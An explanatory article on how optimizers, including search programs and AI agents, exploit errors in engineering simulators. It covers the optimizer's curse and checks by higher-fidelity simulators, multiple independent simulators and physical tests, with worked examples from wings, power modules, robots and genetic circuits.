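# Checking simulated designs with independent simulators and physical tests

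## How optimization finds the errors in a simulator

In simulation-based design, engineers use a computer program called a simulator to predict how a proposed object will perform, instead of building and testing it. Some simulators solve physical equations, such as those for airflow around a wing. Others are statistical models fitted to the results of earlier simulations or experiments. The optimizer is the person, search program or AI system that proposes designs and keeps the ones that score best.

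Engineers use simulators to choose among designs because predicting a design's performance takes much less time and effort than testing it. In *WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), search programs and AI agents design aircraft wings, each described by 38 numbers. A learned simulator scores one wing in about a second, while a detailed airflow calculation takes an average of about 30 processor-core hours. Nobody can tell by looking at a wing whether its lift-to-drag ratio is 31 or 33, so the choice among thousands of candidates depends on the simulator's scores.

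Those scores can be badly wrong. In *RoboBuilder*, Nehme, Nam and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents design small robots from toy-style bricks, motors and a 3D-printed part, then built the ones that crossed an obstacle in simulation. Fifteen designs passed in the first simulator, which relied on public data about the parts, but none of them crossed the real course in 44 tries. Tyres slipped, long frames sagged, joints pulled apart and gears lifted out of mesh. An agent then revised the simulator using bench measurements and videos of the failures. Of the later designs that passed in the revised simulator, 66% crossed the real course.

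### Why the winning design tends to disappoint

Write s(x) for the score that a simulator gives to design x, q(x) for the design's true performance, and e(x) for the simulator error, the difference between them:

s(x) = q(x) + e(x)

A positive e(x) means that the simulator overrates the design. Simulator exploitation occurs when a design scores well because of e(x) rather than q(x). The term doesn't imply intent, since even a program that tries designs at random and keeps the one with the best score will exploit the simulator.

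Suppose the errors average out to zero over all designs. A design picked at random then has an expected error of zero. But the winning design is chosen for its high score, which can come from true performance, error, or both. The table shows the load, in kilonewtons, that each of ten invented brackets can carry.

| Design | True performance q | Simulator error e | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49 | +2 | 51 |
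| B | 52 | −3 | 49 |
| C | 47 | +1 | 48 |
| D | 55 | −2 | 53 |
| E | 50 | +4 | 54 |
| F | 53 | +1 | 54 |
| G | 51 | +7 | 58 |
| H | 48 | −5 | 43 |
| I | 54 | −1 | 53 |
| J | 51 | −4 | 47 |

The ten errors sum to zero. Bracket G has the highest score, 58, but actually carries 51, the average of the ten. The strongest bracket, D, scores only 53. If the search had stopped after E, E would have won with a score of 54 and an error of +4. Trying five more designs raised the winning score by 4 and the winner's true performance by 1.

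Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect, which also goes by the names winner's curse and post-decision surprise. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that it does not depend on a lucky choice of numbers. Let w be the design with the highest score and b the design with the highest true performance. The winner's error is s(w) − q(w). Because q(b) is at least as large as q(w), this error is at least s(w) − q(b). Because s(w) is at least as large as s(b), that quantity is in turn at least s(b) − q(b), which is the simulator error of b. Which design is truly best does not depend on the simulator, so if the simulator is unbiased for each design, the error of b averages zero. The error of w therefore averages zero or more. (The average runs over many searches, since most simulators return the same error every time for the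 same design.)

Smith and Winkler also calculated the size of the bias, in a table that Ben-Haim reprints. They assumed that the designs had equal true performance and independent, normally distributed errors. With two designs, the winner's expected error is 0.56 standard deviations of the simulator error. With three it is 0.85, and with ten it is 1.54. It keeps rising roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of designs, so trying a thousand times as many designs increases the bias, but by far less than a thousandfold.

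The bias is largest when all the designs have the same true performance. When some are clearly better than others, the best one wins more often and the bias shrinks. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the bias for three designs as 0.54 standard deviations when their true values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.21 when they are two apart. Late in a search, when an optimizer is comparing small variations on one good design, the true differences are small and the bias is again close to its maximum.

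Only errors that vary from design to design can change which design wins. If the simulator overrated all ten brackets by 5, every score would rise by 5 and G would still win.

### Optimizers move to where the simulator is worst

The calculation so far assumes that errors are equally large for all designs. They tend to be larger for unusual designs, which makes the problem worse because optimization produces unusual designs. Yang and colleagues note that the error of their learned simulator varies most for wings unlike those in its training data, and the search moves toward such wings. In one run, the simulator predicted lift-to-drag ratios of 32.76 and 35.70 for an AI agent's first two wings, while the airflow calculation gave 32.06 and 33.15. The simulator therefore predicted a gain of 2.9 from the first wing to the second, compared with 1.1 in the airflow calculation.

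Koos and colleagues had similarly observed in robotics that the solutions that score highest in simulation often rely on phenomena that the simulator models badly. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, measured this on a four-legged robot whose gait depends on two numbers. In ten runs, the best gaits from the simulator covered an average of 1,294 mm in simulation and 411 mm on the real robot. They then ran 5,500 gaits in simulation and 5,500 on the robot, and mapped both sets of results. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one seemed to have only one that mattered. Much of the mismatch came from slipping feet and from unstable gaits, in which a small inaccuracy grows quickly.

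The same simulator was quite accurate for many other gaits, which covered more than 900 mm both in simulation and in reality. *20 Years of Reality Gap* (Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis, 2017) reports that simulated and real performance differed by less than 10% for good gaits that a search had also selected for being easy to simulate, but by more than 100% for the gait with the best simulated score. A simulator's average accuracy does not reliably predict its accuracy on the design that scores best.

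The gap between predicted and real outcomes can be extreme. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a theoretical example in which a statistical model is accurate and well calibrated on data from randomized trials, and the analyst estimates the outcome on separate data. The recommended decision can still have a predicted outcome close to the best possible and a real outcome of zero, because the optimization has moved to a region where data are sparse. The example is stylized, but it shows that good accuracy on past data does not guarantee a small gap.

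### A case from power electronics

*Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (Yeh, 2026) optimizes the design of a power module, a block of chips, copper, ceramic and solder that switches current in electric vehicles. Each design specifies three layer thicknesses and one of four ceramics. Yeh wanted to keep warping, stress in the brittle ceramic and strain in the solder low. A finite-element model, which divides the module into thousands of small cells and calculates how each deforms, took 2.9 hours per design. Yeh ran it on 60 designs, fitted a fast learned simulator to 48 of them and kept the other 12 for testing. Search programs then used the learned simulator to score 20,000 designs per run, and Yeh ran 13 of the selected designs through the finite-element model.

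The learned simulator's warpage predictions were within 1.1% of the finite-element results, but its stress predictions were less accurate. The two better search programs each selected a design for lowest ceramic stress. The learned simulator predicted about 9.6 megapascals for each, below the 10.55 of the best of the original 60 designs. The finite-element model gave about 13 for both, so the learned simulator had underestimated the stress by 26.3% and 26.0%.

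The learned simulator underestimated the stress by 16.5% and 13.4% for the designs that these two programs selected as the best compromise among all three aims, but by only 1.3% and 0.3% for the designs they selected for lowest warpage. It underestimated stress most for the designs that the programs had selected using its stress predictions. Most of the designs on the programs' final shortlists also had at least one layer within 1% of the minimum or maximum allowed thickness, where Yeh had the fewest training examples.

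Yeh added the new results to the training data and repeated the search. The error on the lowest-stress designs fell to about 10% and stayed there after another round. No design that Yeh checked in this way had lower ceramic stress than the best of the original 60.

The stress figure depends on how finely the finite-element model divides the module. On four designs, a finer division changed it by −16% to +15%. Yeh therefore treats the stress results as indicative, and the last 10% of error may come from the finite-element model itself. Yeh also did not build the selected designs, so the 26% compares one simulator with a better one, not with a physical module.

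### Coding mistakes, numerical approximation and wrong physics

Engineers verify a simulator by checking whether the program solves its equations correctly, and validate it by checking whether the equations describe the real world. *Mechanics-based solution verification for porous media models* (2015) classes programming mistakes and numerical errors as verification problems, and errors in physical modelling as validation problems.

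A coding mistake makes a program calculate something other than what its author intended. For example, Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper gave the bias for three designs one standard deviation apart as 0.22, but the correct figure is 0.54. They traced the wrong numbers to an error in their simulation that a reader, Tim Nieman, had pointed out. The wrong numbers match the result of comparing the winning design's estimate with the true value of the best design, instead of with the winning design's own true value.

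Even a program without mistakes cannot simulate a continuous process exactly. It divides space and time into steps, and coarse steps give inexact answers. The sensitivity of Yeh's stress figure is an error of this kind. Optimizers can exploit such errors as readily as any other. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (2026), early designs for solar structures scored very highly by exploiting the discrete steps in an optics simulator.

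Some of those solar designs also had unsupported tiers floating in the air, because the simulator was missing physics. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, count omitted phenomena and inaccurate physical constants among the main sources of error in robotics. Nehme and colleagues found one such inaccurate constant when a friction pin that the simulator assumed would hold 24.5 newton-millimetres held only 4.5. Early measurements can also fail to reveal missing physics. An early version of Yeh's finite-element model left out creep, the slow flow of solder under load. It matched the measured warpage to within 0.4% and 4.1% at two stages of manufacture, but its result for the last stage was 68% too low.

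Suppose two teams separately write programs to solve the same equations. If one team makes a coding error, the other may well not make the same one, and the programs will then give different answers. Numerical errors will also show up if the teams use different step sizes or solution methods. But if the equations leave out creep, both programs will give the same wrong warpage. Agreement between the programs is therefore good evidence that the teams solved the equations correctly, but no evidence that the equations are right. Checking the equations requires comparing the programs with a simulator that contains different physics, or with a measurement.

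### Shared and private error

When several simulators score the same design, it helps to split the error of each one in two. For simulator number k:

s_k(x) = q(x) + c(x) + u_k(x)

Here c(x) is the shared error, which all the simulators in use have in common for design x, and u_k(x) is the private error, which only simulator k has. Subtracting simulator 2's score from simulator 1's gives u_1(x) − u_2(x), because the true performance and the shared error cancel. Comparing simulators can therefore reveal private error but cannot measure shared error. A blind spot is a set of designs that every simulator in use wrongly scores as good.

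After the soldering stage, the power module's measured warpage was 376 micrometres. A commercial finite-element model by Lee, Tsai and Chuang, whose published module Yeh set out to reproduce, gave 355, and Yeh's own model gave 308. Comparing only the two models would have revealed their 47-micrometre disagreement, but not that both were too low. Both were also too low at the two later stages.

Whether an error is shared depends on which simulators are in use. If three simulators all leave out creep, they share the resulting error. Adding a fourth that includes creep produces a disagreement that people can investigate.

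Engineers can guard against these errors with four kinds of check. They can re-score the most promising designs on a higher-fidelity simulator, which follows the real system more closely but usually needs more computation per run. They can score each design on several independently built simulators and combine the results into one assessment, so that a design gains less from an error found in only one of them. They can search for designs on which the simulators disagree, since at least one simulator must be wrong about each one. And they can build and test a sample of the designs, which can expose an error even when every simulator shares it.

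## Checking with simulators of increasing fidelity

A higher-fidelity simulator is usually too slow to run on every design. Yeh's finite-element model took 2.9 hours per power module, so running it on 20,000 designs one after another would have taken more than six years. Running it on 13 selected designs took about 38 hours. Multi-fidelity methods use a fast simulator to score many designs and a slower, higher-fidelity one to score a few.

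### Screening and re-scoring

The optimizer scores every candidate with a fast simulator and shortlists the best. A slower, higher-fidelity simulator then scores the shortlist. The engineer either re-ranks the shortlist by the new scores and takes the winner, or uses those scores to correct the fast simulator and searches again. *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger, 2018) calls screening candidates with the fast simulator "filtering" and repeatedly correcting that simulator "adaptation".

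In the previous section's example of ten invented brackets, G, E and F scored highest in the low-fidelity simulator. They actually carry 51, 50 and 53 kilonewtons. If an error-free, high-fidelity simulator re-scores these three, the engineer picks F instead of G and gains 2 kilonewtons. Bracket D would have carried 55 kilonewtons, but its low-fidelity score of 53 left it just off the shortlist. A shortlist of five would have included it.

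The faster simulator may be a statistical model fitted to earlier runs of the slower one, as Yeh's was. It may also solve simpler equations, or the same equations on a coarser grid. For turbulent airflow, Peherstorfer and colleagues describe three levels of detail. The most detailed simulators calculate the turbulence down to its smallest scale, faster ones leave out the small-scale behaviour, and the fastest calculate a flow averaged over time.

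### Correcting the cheap simulator

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2000), in *Predicting the Output from a Complex Computer Code*, introduced what became the standard correction, with two versions of an oil-reservoir simulator as their example. Researchers still use it, for instance in *Bayesian Emulation of Multi-fidelity Earth System Modelling Using Hierarchical Gaussian Processes* (2026). For a design x, the formula is

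y_high(x) = ρ · y_low(x) + δ(x)

Here y_low(x) is the low-fidelity simulator's score and y_high(x) is the high-fidelity simulator's. The scaling factor ρ is the same for all designs, and is below 1 if, for example, the low-fidelity simulator exaggerates the differences between designs. The term δ(x) is the remaining difference, which varies from design to design.

For a design that both simulators have scored, δ(x) can be calculated by subtraction. For other designs, Kennedy and O'Hagan estimate it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that fits a smooth curve through known points and gives a margin of uncertainty that widens away from them. Analysts usually estimate ρ from the same data by maximum likelihood or Bayesian methods, according to *Fixed-budget optimal designs for multi-fidelity computer experiments* (2024).

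Suppose an engineer wants to choose the height of a bracket's stiffening rib. The low-fidelity simulator has scored five heights, and the high-fidelity simulator has scored three of them. To keep the arithmetic simple, let ρ be 0.8, and let δ at each height without a high-fidelity score be the average of δ at the two neighbouring heights. The scores are again loads in kilonewtons.

| Rib height (mm) | Cheap score | 0.8 × cheap score | Costly score | δ | Corrected score |
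|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 32 | 34 | +2 | 34 |
| 20 | 55 | 44 | not run | +1 (estimated) | 45 |
| 30 | 65 | 52 | 52 | 0 | 52 |
| 40 | 75 | 60 | not run | −7 (estimated) | 53 |
| 50 | 80 | 64 | 50 | −14 | 50 |

The 50 mm rib scores best in the low-fidelity simulator, but the 40 mm rib has the best corrected score. The engineer has not yet run the high-fidelity simulator on the 40 mm rib, so they would do that next, replace the estimated −7 with a calculated value, and repeat. The choice of ρ matters little in this example. With ρ = 1, the same three high-fidelity runs give estimates of 45.5 and 53.5 for the two heights that have not been run.

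*Combining additivity and active subspaces for high-dimensional Gaussian process modeling* (2024) states two of the formula's strong assumptions. The first is that δ is statistically independent of the low-fidelity scores. The second is that once a design's low-fidelity score is known, the low-fidelity scores of other designs add no information about its high-fidelity score. *Conglomerate Multi-Fidelity Gaussian Process Modeling, with Application to Heavy-Ion Collisions* (2022) points out that with more than two simulators, the method also needs a ranking from lowest to highest fidelity. There may be no such ranking if one simulator has a fine grid and long time steps and another has a coarse grid and short time steps.

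The usual Gaussian process also assumes that scores vary equally smoothly across the whole range of designs. *Transfer Learning Architectures for Scalable Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Errington and colleagues, 2026) compares the standard correction with neural networks that learn from low-fidelity scores and then adjust to a few high-fidelity ones. On a smooth test function with two variables, the standard correction did better than all the networks. On a set of 608 porous crystals, the standard correction fell short of the best crystal by 6.55 on average, compared with 0.41 for the best network.

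### Trust regions

A correction learned from a few designs is least reliable far away from them, and a search for the highest corrected score can easily end up there. A trust region limits how far the optimizer may move before someone consults the costly simulator. Peherstorfer and colleagues give the procedure in a form that goes back to Alexandrov and colleagues:

1. Run the costly simulator on the current design. Adjust the cheap simulator so that it gives the same score there, and the same rate of change as each design variable changes.
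2. Use the adjusted cheap simulator to find the best design within a distance Δ of the current one.
3. Run the costly simulator on that design, and move to it only if its costly score is better.
4. Divide the actual gain by the gain that the cheap simulator predicted. If the ratio is low, reduce Δ. If it is high, increase Δ up to a fixed maximum. Then start again.

The two wings from *WingBench* in the previous section show how the ratio works, although Yang and colleagues did not use a trust region. The second wing really was better, so the optimizer would have moved to it. But the actual gain was only about 0.4 times the predicted gain, so with a threshold of 0.5, for example, the optimizer would have had to shorten its next step.

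*BISTRO* (2025) notes that when the low-fidelity simulator is more informative, Δ can grow and the search needs fewer high-fidelity runs. The matching in step 1 ensures that the search converges to a local optimum of the high-fidelity simulator, meaning the best design in its neighbourhood, whatever the quality of the low-fidelity one. *Multi-Fidelity Methods for Optimization* (2024) warns that trust-region methods may perform poorly when the scores have several separate peaks.

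### When the cheap simulator misleads the search

Methods that search the whole design space have no such restriction. In multi-fidelity Bayesian optimization, an algorithm fits one statistical model to the scores from all the simulators. It uses this model to choose the next design and which simulator to run on it, weighing the information it expects to gain against the computation required. If the low-fidelity simulator is a poor approximation, this method can perform worse than one that ignores that simulator.

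Mikkola, Martinelli and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Unreliable Information Sources*, tested multi-fidelity search on a standard function with six variables. Each high-fidelity run used 1 unit of the search budget and each low-fidelity run used 0.2. When the low-fidelity source was a slightly distorted copy of the function, the multi-fidelity search found good designs sooner than a search that used only high-fidelity runs. It never caught up with that search when the low-fidelity source was an unrelated function. Mikkola and colleagues suspect that the algorithm wasted its budget on establishing that the two sources were unrelated. Even when they raised the budget used by each low-fidelity run to 0.8 units, one algorithm spent 82% of its budget on the unrelated source.

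Their safeguard, rMFBO (robust multi-fidelity Bayesian optimization), runs two searches side by side. One is an ordinary multi-fidelity search. The other imitates a search that uses only the costly simulator. In each round both propose a run, and the algorithm carries out the costly-only proposal unless two conditions hold:

- The multi-fidelity model can already predict the costly score of the costly-only proposal, with a standard deviation of at most c₁.
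- The multi-fidelity proposal promises at least c₂ of information about the best achievable score per unit of cost.

If both conditions hold, the algorithm carries out the multi-fidelity proposal. It also passes the model's predicted score, in place of a simulated one, to the search that uses only the high-fidelity simulator. That search can then continue almost as if the simulation had been run, so the algorithm's results cannot differ much from what the high-fidelity simulator alone would have found.

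Mikkola and colleagues prove a "no harm" theorem to this effect. Let regret be the gap between the best possible costly score and the costly score of the design that a search returns. Then, with high probability,

regret of rMFBO ≤ regret of the costly-only search + ε · max(T · M · d^(T+1), 2)

The budget for rMFBO includes one extra high-fidelity run. T is the number of high-fidelity runs the original budget allows, d is the number of design variables, and M ≥ 1 measures how strongly small changes in the data shift the next proposal. The engineer chooses a tolerance ε and a confidence level q, which determine c₁ = ε / √(−2 ln(1 − q)). For example, a tolerance of 0.1 with 90% confidence gives a c₁ of about 0.05.

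The guarantee weakens quickly as the search goes on. With six variables and ten high-fidelity runs, d^(T+1) is about 363 million, which makes the bound useless for scores between 0 and 1. Mikkola and colleagues say it has practical value only in the first rounds. It also assumes that the statistical model correctly describes how scores vary, and it covers only single-objective searches, as *Multi-Objective Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Causal Priors* (2026) notes. The experiments are more encouraging, since rMFBO stayed close to the search that used only high-fidelity runs when given the unrelated source, and kept much of the speed-up when given the good one.

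Lee and colleagues found that correlation with a high-fidelity simulator's scores can be the wrong thing to check when looking for a bad low-fidelity simulator. For one chemistry problem, they built 126 test conditions, separately varying the overall correlation between the two simulators' scores and the number of candidates shared by their top tens. The advantage of neural networks over the standard correction depended strongly on the number of shared candidates and hardly at all on the overall correlation.

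### Fidelity regret

Flynn (2026), in *Fidelity Regret*, measured directly how much an optimizer loses by trusting a cheap simulator's favourite. If d_cheap is the design with the highest cheap score, and s_ref is the score from a more detailed reference simulator, then

fidelity regret = (highest s_ref of any design) − s_ref(d_cheap)

Normalized regret is regret divided by the difference between the best and worst reference scores. It runs from 0 for the best design to 1 for the worst. With true performance as the reference, the regret for the ten brackets is 55 − 51 = 4 kilonewtons. The weakest bracket carries 47 kilonewtons, so the normalized regret is 4/(55 − 47) = 0.5.

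Flynn's designs are genetic circuits, sets of genes that make a cell follow a logical rule, such as producing a protein only when two chemicals are both present. Designers assemble them from gates that laboratories have measured one at a time. The cheap simulator calculates the average output of a circuit and scores how far its "on" level exceeds its "off" level. The reference simulators score four other properties:

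- signal quality, taking into account the variation between individual cells
- the separation between the "on" and "off" signals
- growth burden, meaning how much the circuit slows the cell's growth
- response time

Flynn scored all 21,362 combinations of three or four gates from five gate libraries covering three organisms, so the regret figures for these combinations involve no sampling. Across 72 cases, each with a particular library, circuit layout and reference, mean normalized regret was 0.369. Normalized regret was at least 0.5 in 25 cases and zero in only 6.

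The regret depended heavily on the property. For one yeast library, it averaged 0.113 for signal quality and 0.801 for growth burden. The low-fidelity simulator doesn't model growth burden, and the designs it ranked highest typically fell at the 55th percentile on that property, little better than designs picked at random. Some of the regret therefore comes from scoring a different property rather than from predicting the right one badly.

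More search often led to worse designs. Flynn had two conventional search programs optimize the low-fidelity score in 16 set-ups. Their average shortfall on growth burden was between 0.79 and 3.25 times that of the low-fidelity simulator's top-ranked design. Language models behaved similarly when they could see the low-fidelity score. When Flynn asked them to propose a circuit, returned its score and asked for a better one, mean normalized regret rose from 0.602 after one round to 0.742 after five. In an evolutionary version of the search, it rose from 0.605 to 0.711 over four generations. When the models made independent proposals without seeing any scores, and Flynn kept the one with the best low-fidelity score, regret fell from 0.901 to 0.782 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and barely changed for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures are based on nine or ten runs per point, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

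Opus, the stronger model, also produced slightly worse results. It found the design that the low-fidelity simulator scored highest in 86.4% of runs, compared with 60.0% for Haiku, and its normalized regret was 0.053 higher.

Regret might rise in any long search, even one with a good simulator. Flynn tested this with a matched control on one yeast circuit, scoring the same proposals, selected by the same lower-fidelity simulator scores, against two references. For growth burden, where the design that the lower-fidelity simulator ranks highest has a regret of 0.771, regret rose from 0.558 to 0.674 as the search continued. For signal separation, where the simulator and the reference rank the same design highest, regret fell from 0.313 to 0.199.

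### Which remedies worked

The most successful remedy was one of the simplest. Flynn used 34% of the budget to re-score the fast simulator's top designs with the reference, then chose the best of them. Over 360 combinations of library, circuit, reference and budget, regret exceeded the best achievable by an average of 0.016, compared with 0.305 when using the fast simulator alone and 0.034 when using the whole budget on the reference. Re-scoring beat the fast simulator alone in 330 of the 360 combinations, and equalled or beat the reference alone in 198.

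Flynn tested other remedies with conventional search programs on two libraries, with a budget equivalent to two seconds of computing. In the table, 1 means that the search found the reference's best design, 0 means that it did as well as the design the low-fidelity simulator ranked best, and negative numbers mean that it did worse.

| Score given to the search | Yeast, growth burden | Yeast, signal quality | *E. coli*, growth burden | *E. coli*, signal quality |
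|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap score | 0.007 | −0.720 | −0.724 | 0.155 |
| Reference score | 0.944 | −2.168 | 0.555 | 0.433 |
| Corrected cheap score | 0.770 | too costly | −0.479 | too costly |
| Risk-averse ensemble score | 0.152 | −3.499 | −1.978 | 0.063 |

Using only the reference simulator failed badly for signal quality in yeast, because the budget allowed only about 32 runs, too few for the search to make progress. The correction helped in both cases where Flynn's budget allowed it, though on *E. coli* the result was still worse than the design that the fast simulator ranked first. For signal quality, corrections also did much worse on the designs that mattered, which were those that search programs had selected. On these designs, they explained a median of 21% of the variation in the gap between fast and reference scores, compared with 52% to 97% on randomly chosen test designs. However,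 there were only 4 to 31 selected designs per library.

The risk-averse score was meant to avoid designs whose scores are uncertain. It used eight copies of the low-fidelity simulator with slightly different constants, and rated each design by its worst results across the copies. It did worse than the ordinary low-fidelity score in three of the four columns. The disagreement among the copies had almost no relation to how far a design fell short on the reference (median rank correlation 0.094), perhaps because changing a simulator's constants does not add the physics it leaves out. Ensembles of simulators with different structures may do better.

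More elaborate methods improved little on simple policies. Flynn tried four algorithms that decide during the search which simulator to run, including an approximate version of rMFBO. With at least 128 reference runs available, the best of them never differed from the best simple policy by more than 0.106 in normalized regret.

These numbers may not transfer directly to other problems. Flynn chose the 34% share and evaluated the rule on the same 360 combinations. The main calculation also ignored the order of gates within a circuit. When Flynn included the order in eight cases, regret stayed above zero in all of them but fell from 0.999 to 0.123 in one. Most importantly, the reference is itself a simulator. It predicts how whole circuits behave from measurements of single gates, and Flynn built no circuits to test those predictions.

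### Choosing a simulator for each driving test

Re-scoring only the top designs uses the high-fidelity simulator where low-fidelity scores are high. Another option is to use it where the two simulators are likely to disagree. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) does this for automated driving, where the optimizer searches for traffic scenarios in which a car's software fails. Its low-fidelity simulators give the software the exact positions of obstacles and use simplified motion. The high-fidelity ones have detailed physics and, in two of the three test cases, simulated laser sensors. They take 1.8 to 4 times as long to run.

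Sorokin and colleagues first ran 592 scenarios in both kinds of simulator. The verdicts matched in 78.5% of them for one driving system and 62.3% for the other, but most of these matches were scenarios that passed in both simulators. Of the scenarios that failed in the high-fidelity simulator, only 11% and 25%, respectively, also failed in the low-fidelity one. The team then trained a classifier to predict whether the verdicts would match from a scenario's settings, such as the speeds of the car and a pedestrian. The search runs a scenario in the low-fidelity simulator if the predicted probability of a match is above 0.8, and in the high-fidelity one otherwise.

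In the same search time, SimFusion found an average of 156 failures that the high-fidelity simulator confirmed, compared with 74 for a search that used only the high-fidelity simulator. It also needed 31% fewer high-fidelity runs during the search. However, SimFusion found only 17% more failures for one driving system and 22% more for the other than a version that chose between the simulators at random. Much of the gain over using the high-fidelity simulator alone therefore seems to come from including low-fidelity runs at all, and a smaller part from the classifier.

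Sorokin and colleagues also sampled scenarios that had passed in the lower-fidelity simulator and that SimFusion had never run in the higher-fidelity one. When they ran this sample in the higher-fidelity simulator, 20% of the emergency-braking scenarios and 16% of the highway scenarios failed.

### Early rejections and inherited assumptions

Those missed failures are the counterpart of bracket D. A high-fidelity simulator can correct the score of a design that reaches it, but it never evaluates the designs that the low-fidelity simulator wrongly rejects. An engineer who looks only at the shortlist will also underestimate the problem. Flynn estimated fidelity regret from only the designs with the best low-fidelity scores and got figures that were too low at every sample size. Estimates from randomly chosen designs came closer to the true figure as the sample grew.

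The other weakness, which Peherstorfer and colleagues point out, is that almost all multi-fidelity methods treat the highest-fidelity simulator as the truth, although it is also an approximation. The guarantees for trust regions and rMFBO likewise apply to that simulator's scores. The correction δ(x) cannot remove any error that the two simulators share, because it is calculated only from their scores.

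How much error a cheap simulator and a costly one share depends on how they differ. A finer grid reduces numerical error but does not add missing physics such as creep. Simulating turbulence in full detail instead of averaging it removes an assumption, but both simulators may still use the same wrong air temperature. A physical test as the final check would not depend on any of the simulators' assumptions.

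In Flynn's ladder, the growth-burden reference can repeat errors made by the lower-fidelity simulator. The reference looks up how much each gate slows the cell at a given input signal, and it takes that signal from the lower-fidelity simulator. If the signal is wrong, the growth burden can be wrong too, and re-scoring the circuit will not reveal the mistake.

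## Scoring designs on several independently built simulators

Re-scoring depends on one simulator being better than the others. Engineers can instead score each design on several simulators that different teams built separately, without deciding which is most accurate. How they combine the scores determines how much a design can still gain from one simulator's error.

### Rules for combining scores

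Suppose that three simulators score each design. The engineer could rank the designs by:

- the mean of the three scores
- the lowest of the three scores, known as the worst case
- the mean minus a penalty for spread, such as half the standard deviation (SD) of the three scores

Another rule, the unanimous pass, sets a minimum score and rejects any design that falls below it in even one simulator. The engineer then chooses among the remaining designs on other grounds, such as weight. The table shows the results of applying these rules to four more invented brackets, with loads in kilonewtons.

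| Bracket | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 | Simulator 3 | Mean | Lowest | Mean − ½ SD | Weight (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 48 | 52 | 80 | 60 | 48 | 52.9 | 2.1 |
| L | 54 | 55 | 56 | 55 | 54 | 54.6 | 2.0 |
| M | 52 | 58 | 64 | 58 | 52 | 55.6 | 2.2 |
| N | 51 | 52 | 53 | 52 | 51 | 51.6 | 1.6 |

Each of the four rules gives a different winner. K has the best mean, and L has the best worst case. M has the best mean after subtracting half a standard deviation as a penalty, but subtracting a full standard deviation would make L the winner. If a bracket must carry at least 50 kilonewtons in every simulator, K fails in simulator 1, and N is the lightest of the three that pass.

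K's mean is high because of simulator 3. If simulator 3 is wrong and the other two are right, K carries only about 50 kilonewtons, and using the mean leads to a bad choice. But if simulators 1 and 2 leave out something that makes K strong, and it really carries 80, then using any of the other three rules means rejecting by far the best bracket.

The earlier split of each score into true performance q, shared error c and private error u_k shows what these rules can achieve:

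mean score = q(x) + c(x) + mean of the u_k(x)

lowest score = q(x) + c(x) + lowest of the u_k(x)

The spread of the scores depends only on the private errors. Averaging partly cancels these errors, by an amount that depends on how strongly they are correlated. Under the worst-case rule, a design benefits from private error only if every simulator's private error is in its favour. With three simulators whose errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, that happens for one random design in eight.

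Every rule leaves the shared error c(x) unchanged. Suppose bracket N really carries 45 kilonewtons, and all three simulators overrate it by about 7 kilonewtons because they leave out the same weakness. Its scores are close together, so the penalty for spread is almost zero, and it passes the unanimous test even though it is too weak.

Stricter rules also discard more good designs. The 2021 review by Muratore and colleagues describes an extreme form of the worst-case rule in robotics, in which an adversary chooses disturbances to make the robot's controller fail. An unrestricted adversary can always create conditions in which no controller succeeds, so the controller learns nothing. The review also describes a compromise by Rajeswaran and colleagues, who optimized a low quantile of the scores instead of the lowest score.

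### Many versions of one simulator

The easiest way to get several simulators is to vary the constants of one, such as masses and friction coefficients. Roboticists call this domain randomization. The design in this case is the controller, the program that moves the robot. Roboticists usually do not know the real robot's exact constants, so they look for a controller that works across a range of them.

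A search over a limited number of versions can still be misled. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, define the simulation optimization bias to measure this. Let J(θ, ξ) be the score of controller θ when the simulator uses the constants ξ, and let Ĵ_n(θ) be the controller's average score over n randomly drawn sets of constants. Then

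simulation optimization bias = E[max_θ Ĵ_n(θ)] − max_θ E[J(θ, ξ)]

where E stands for the average over random draws of the constants. The left-hand term is the score that the search expects to report for its winner. The right-hand term is the best score that any controller can achieve on average over all possible constants.

For example, suppose friction is low or high with equal probability. One controller scores 60 on low friction and 40 on high, and another does the reverse, so both average 50. If the search draws one friction value, the winning score is always 60, so the bias is 10. With two draws, the winning score is 60 if the values match and 50 if they differ. Each happens half the time, so the expected winning score is 55 and the bias is 5. With four draws, the bias is 3.75.

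The bias is never negative because, as in Ben-Haim's proof, the search could always have picked the controller that is truly best on average. The bias also never grows as the number of draws increases. An average over n + 1 draws equals the average of n + 1 averages over n draws, each leaving out a different draw. Choosing a separate winner for each of these averages does at least as well as choosing a single winner for all of them.

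Muratore and colleagues built a training algorithm, SPOTA, that estimates this bias and uses the estimate to decide when to stop training. They tested it on two laboratory devices, one that balances a ball and one that balances a pole on a moving cart. Controllers trained only in simulation worked on the real devices.

The guarantee is limited because the bias compares a sample of one simulator's versions only with the full set of those versions, so it can fall to zero even when every version leaves out the same physics. Flynn's risk-averse score for genetic circuits had this problem because it varied only the constants.

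Simulators with different equations or solution methods can disagree in ways that changing the constants in one simulator would not produce. The review by Muratore and colleagues gives an example from physics engines, which are general-purpose programs that calculate how solid objects move and collide. Running controllers trained in the Vortex engine on the Bullet engine, and vice versa, revealed notable differences. Typical causes are different numerical solvers and different models of friction and contact.

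### Training a humanoid robot on three engines

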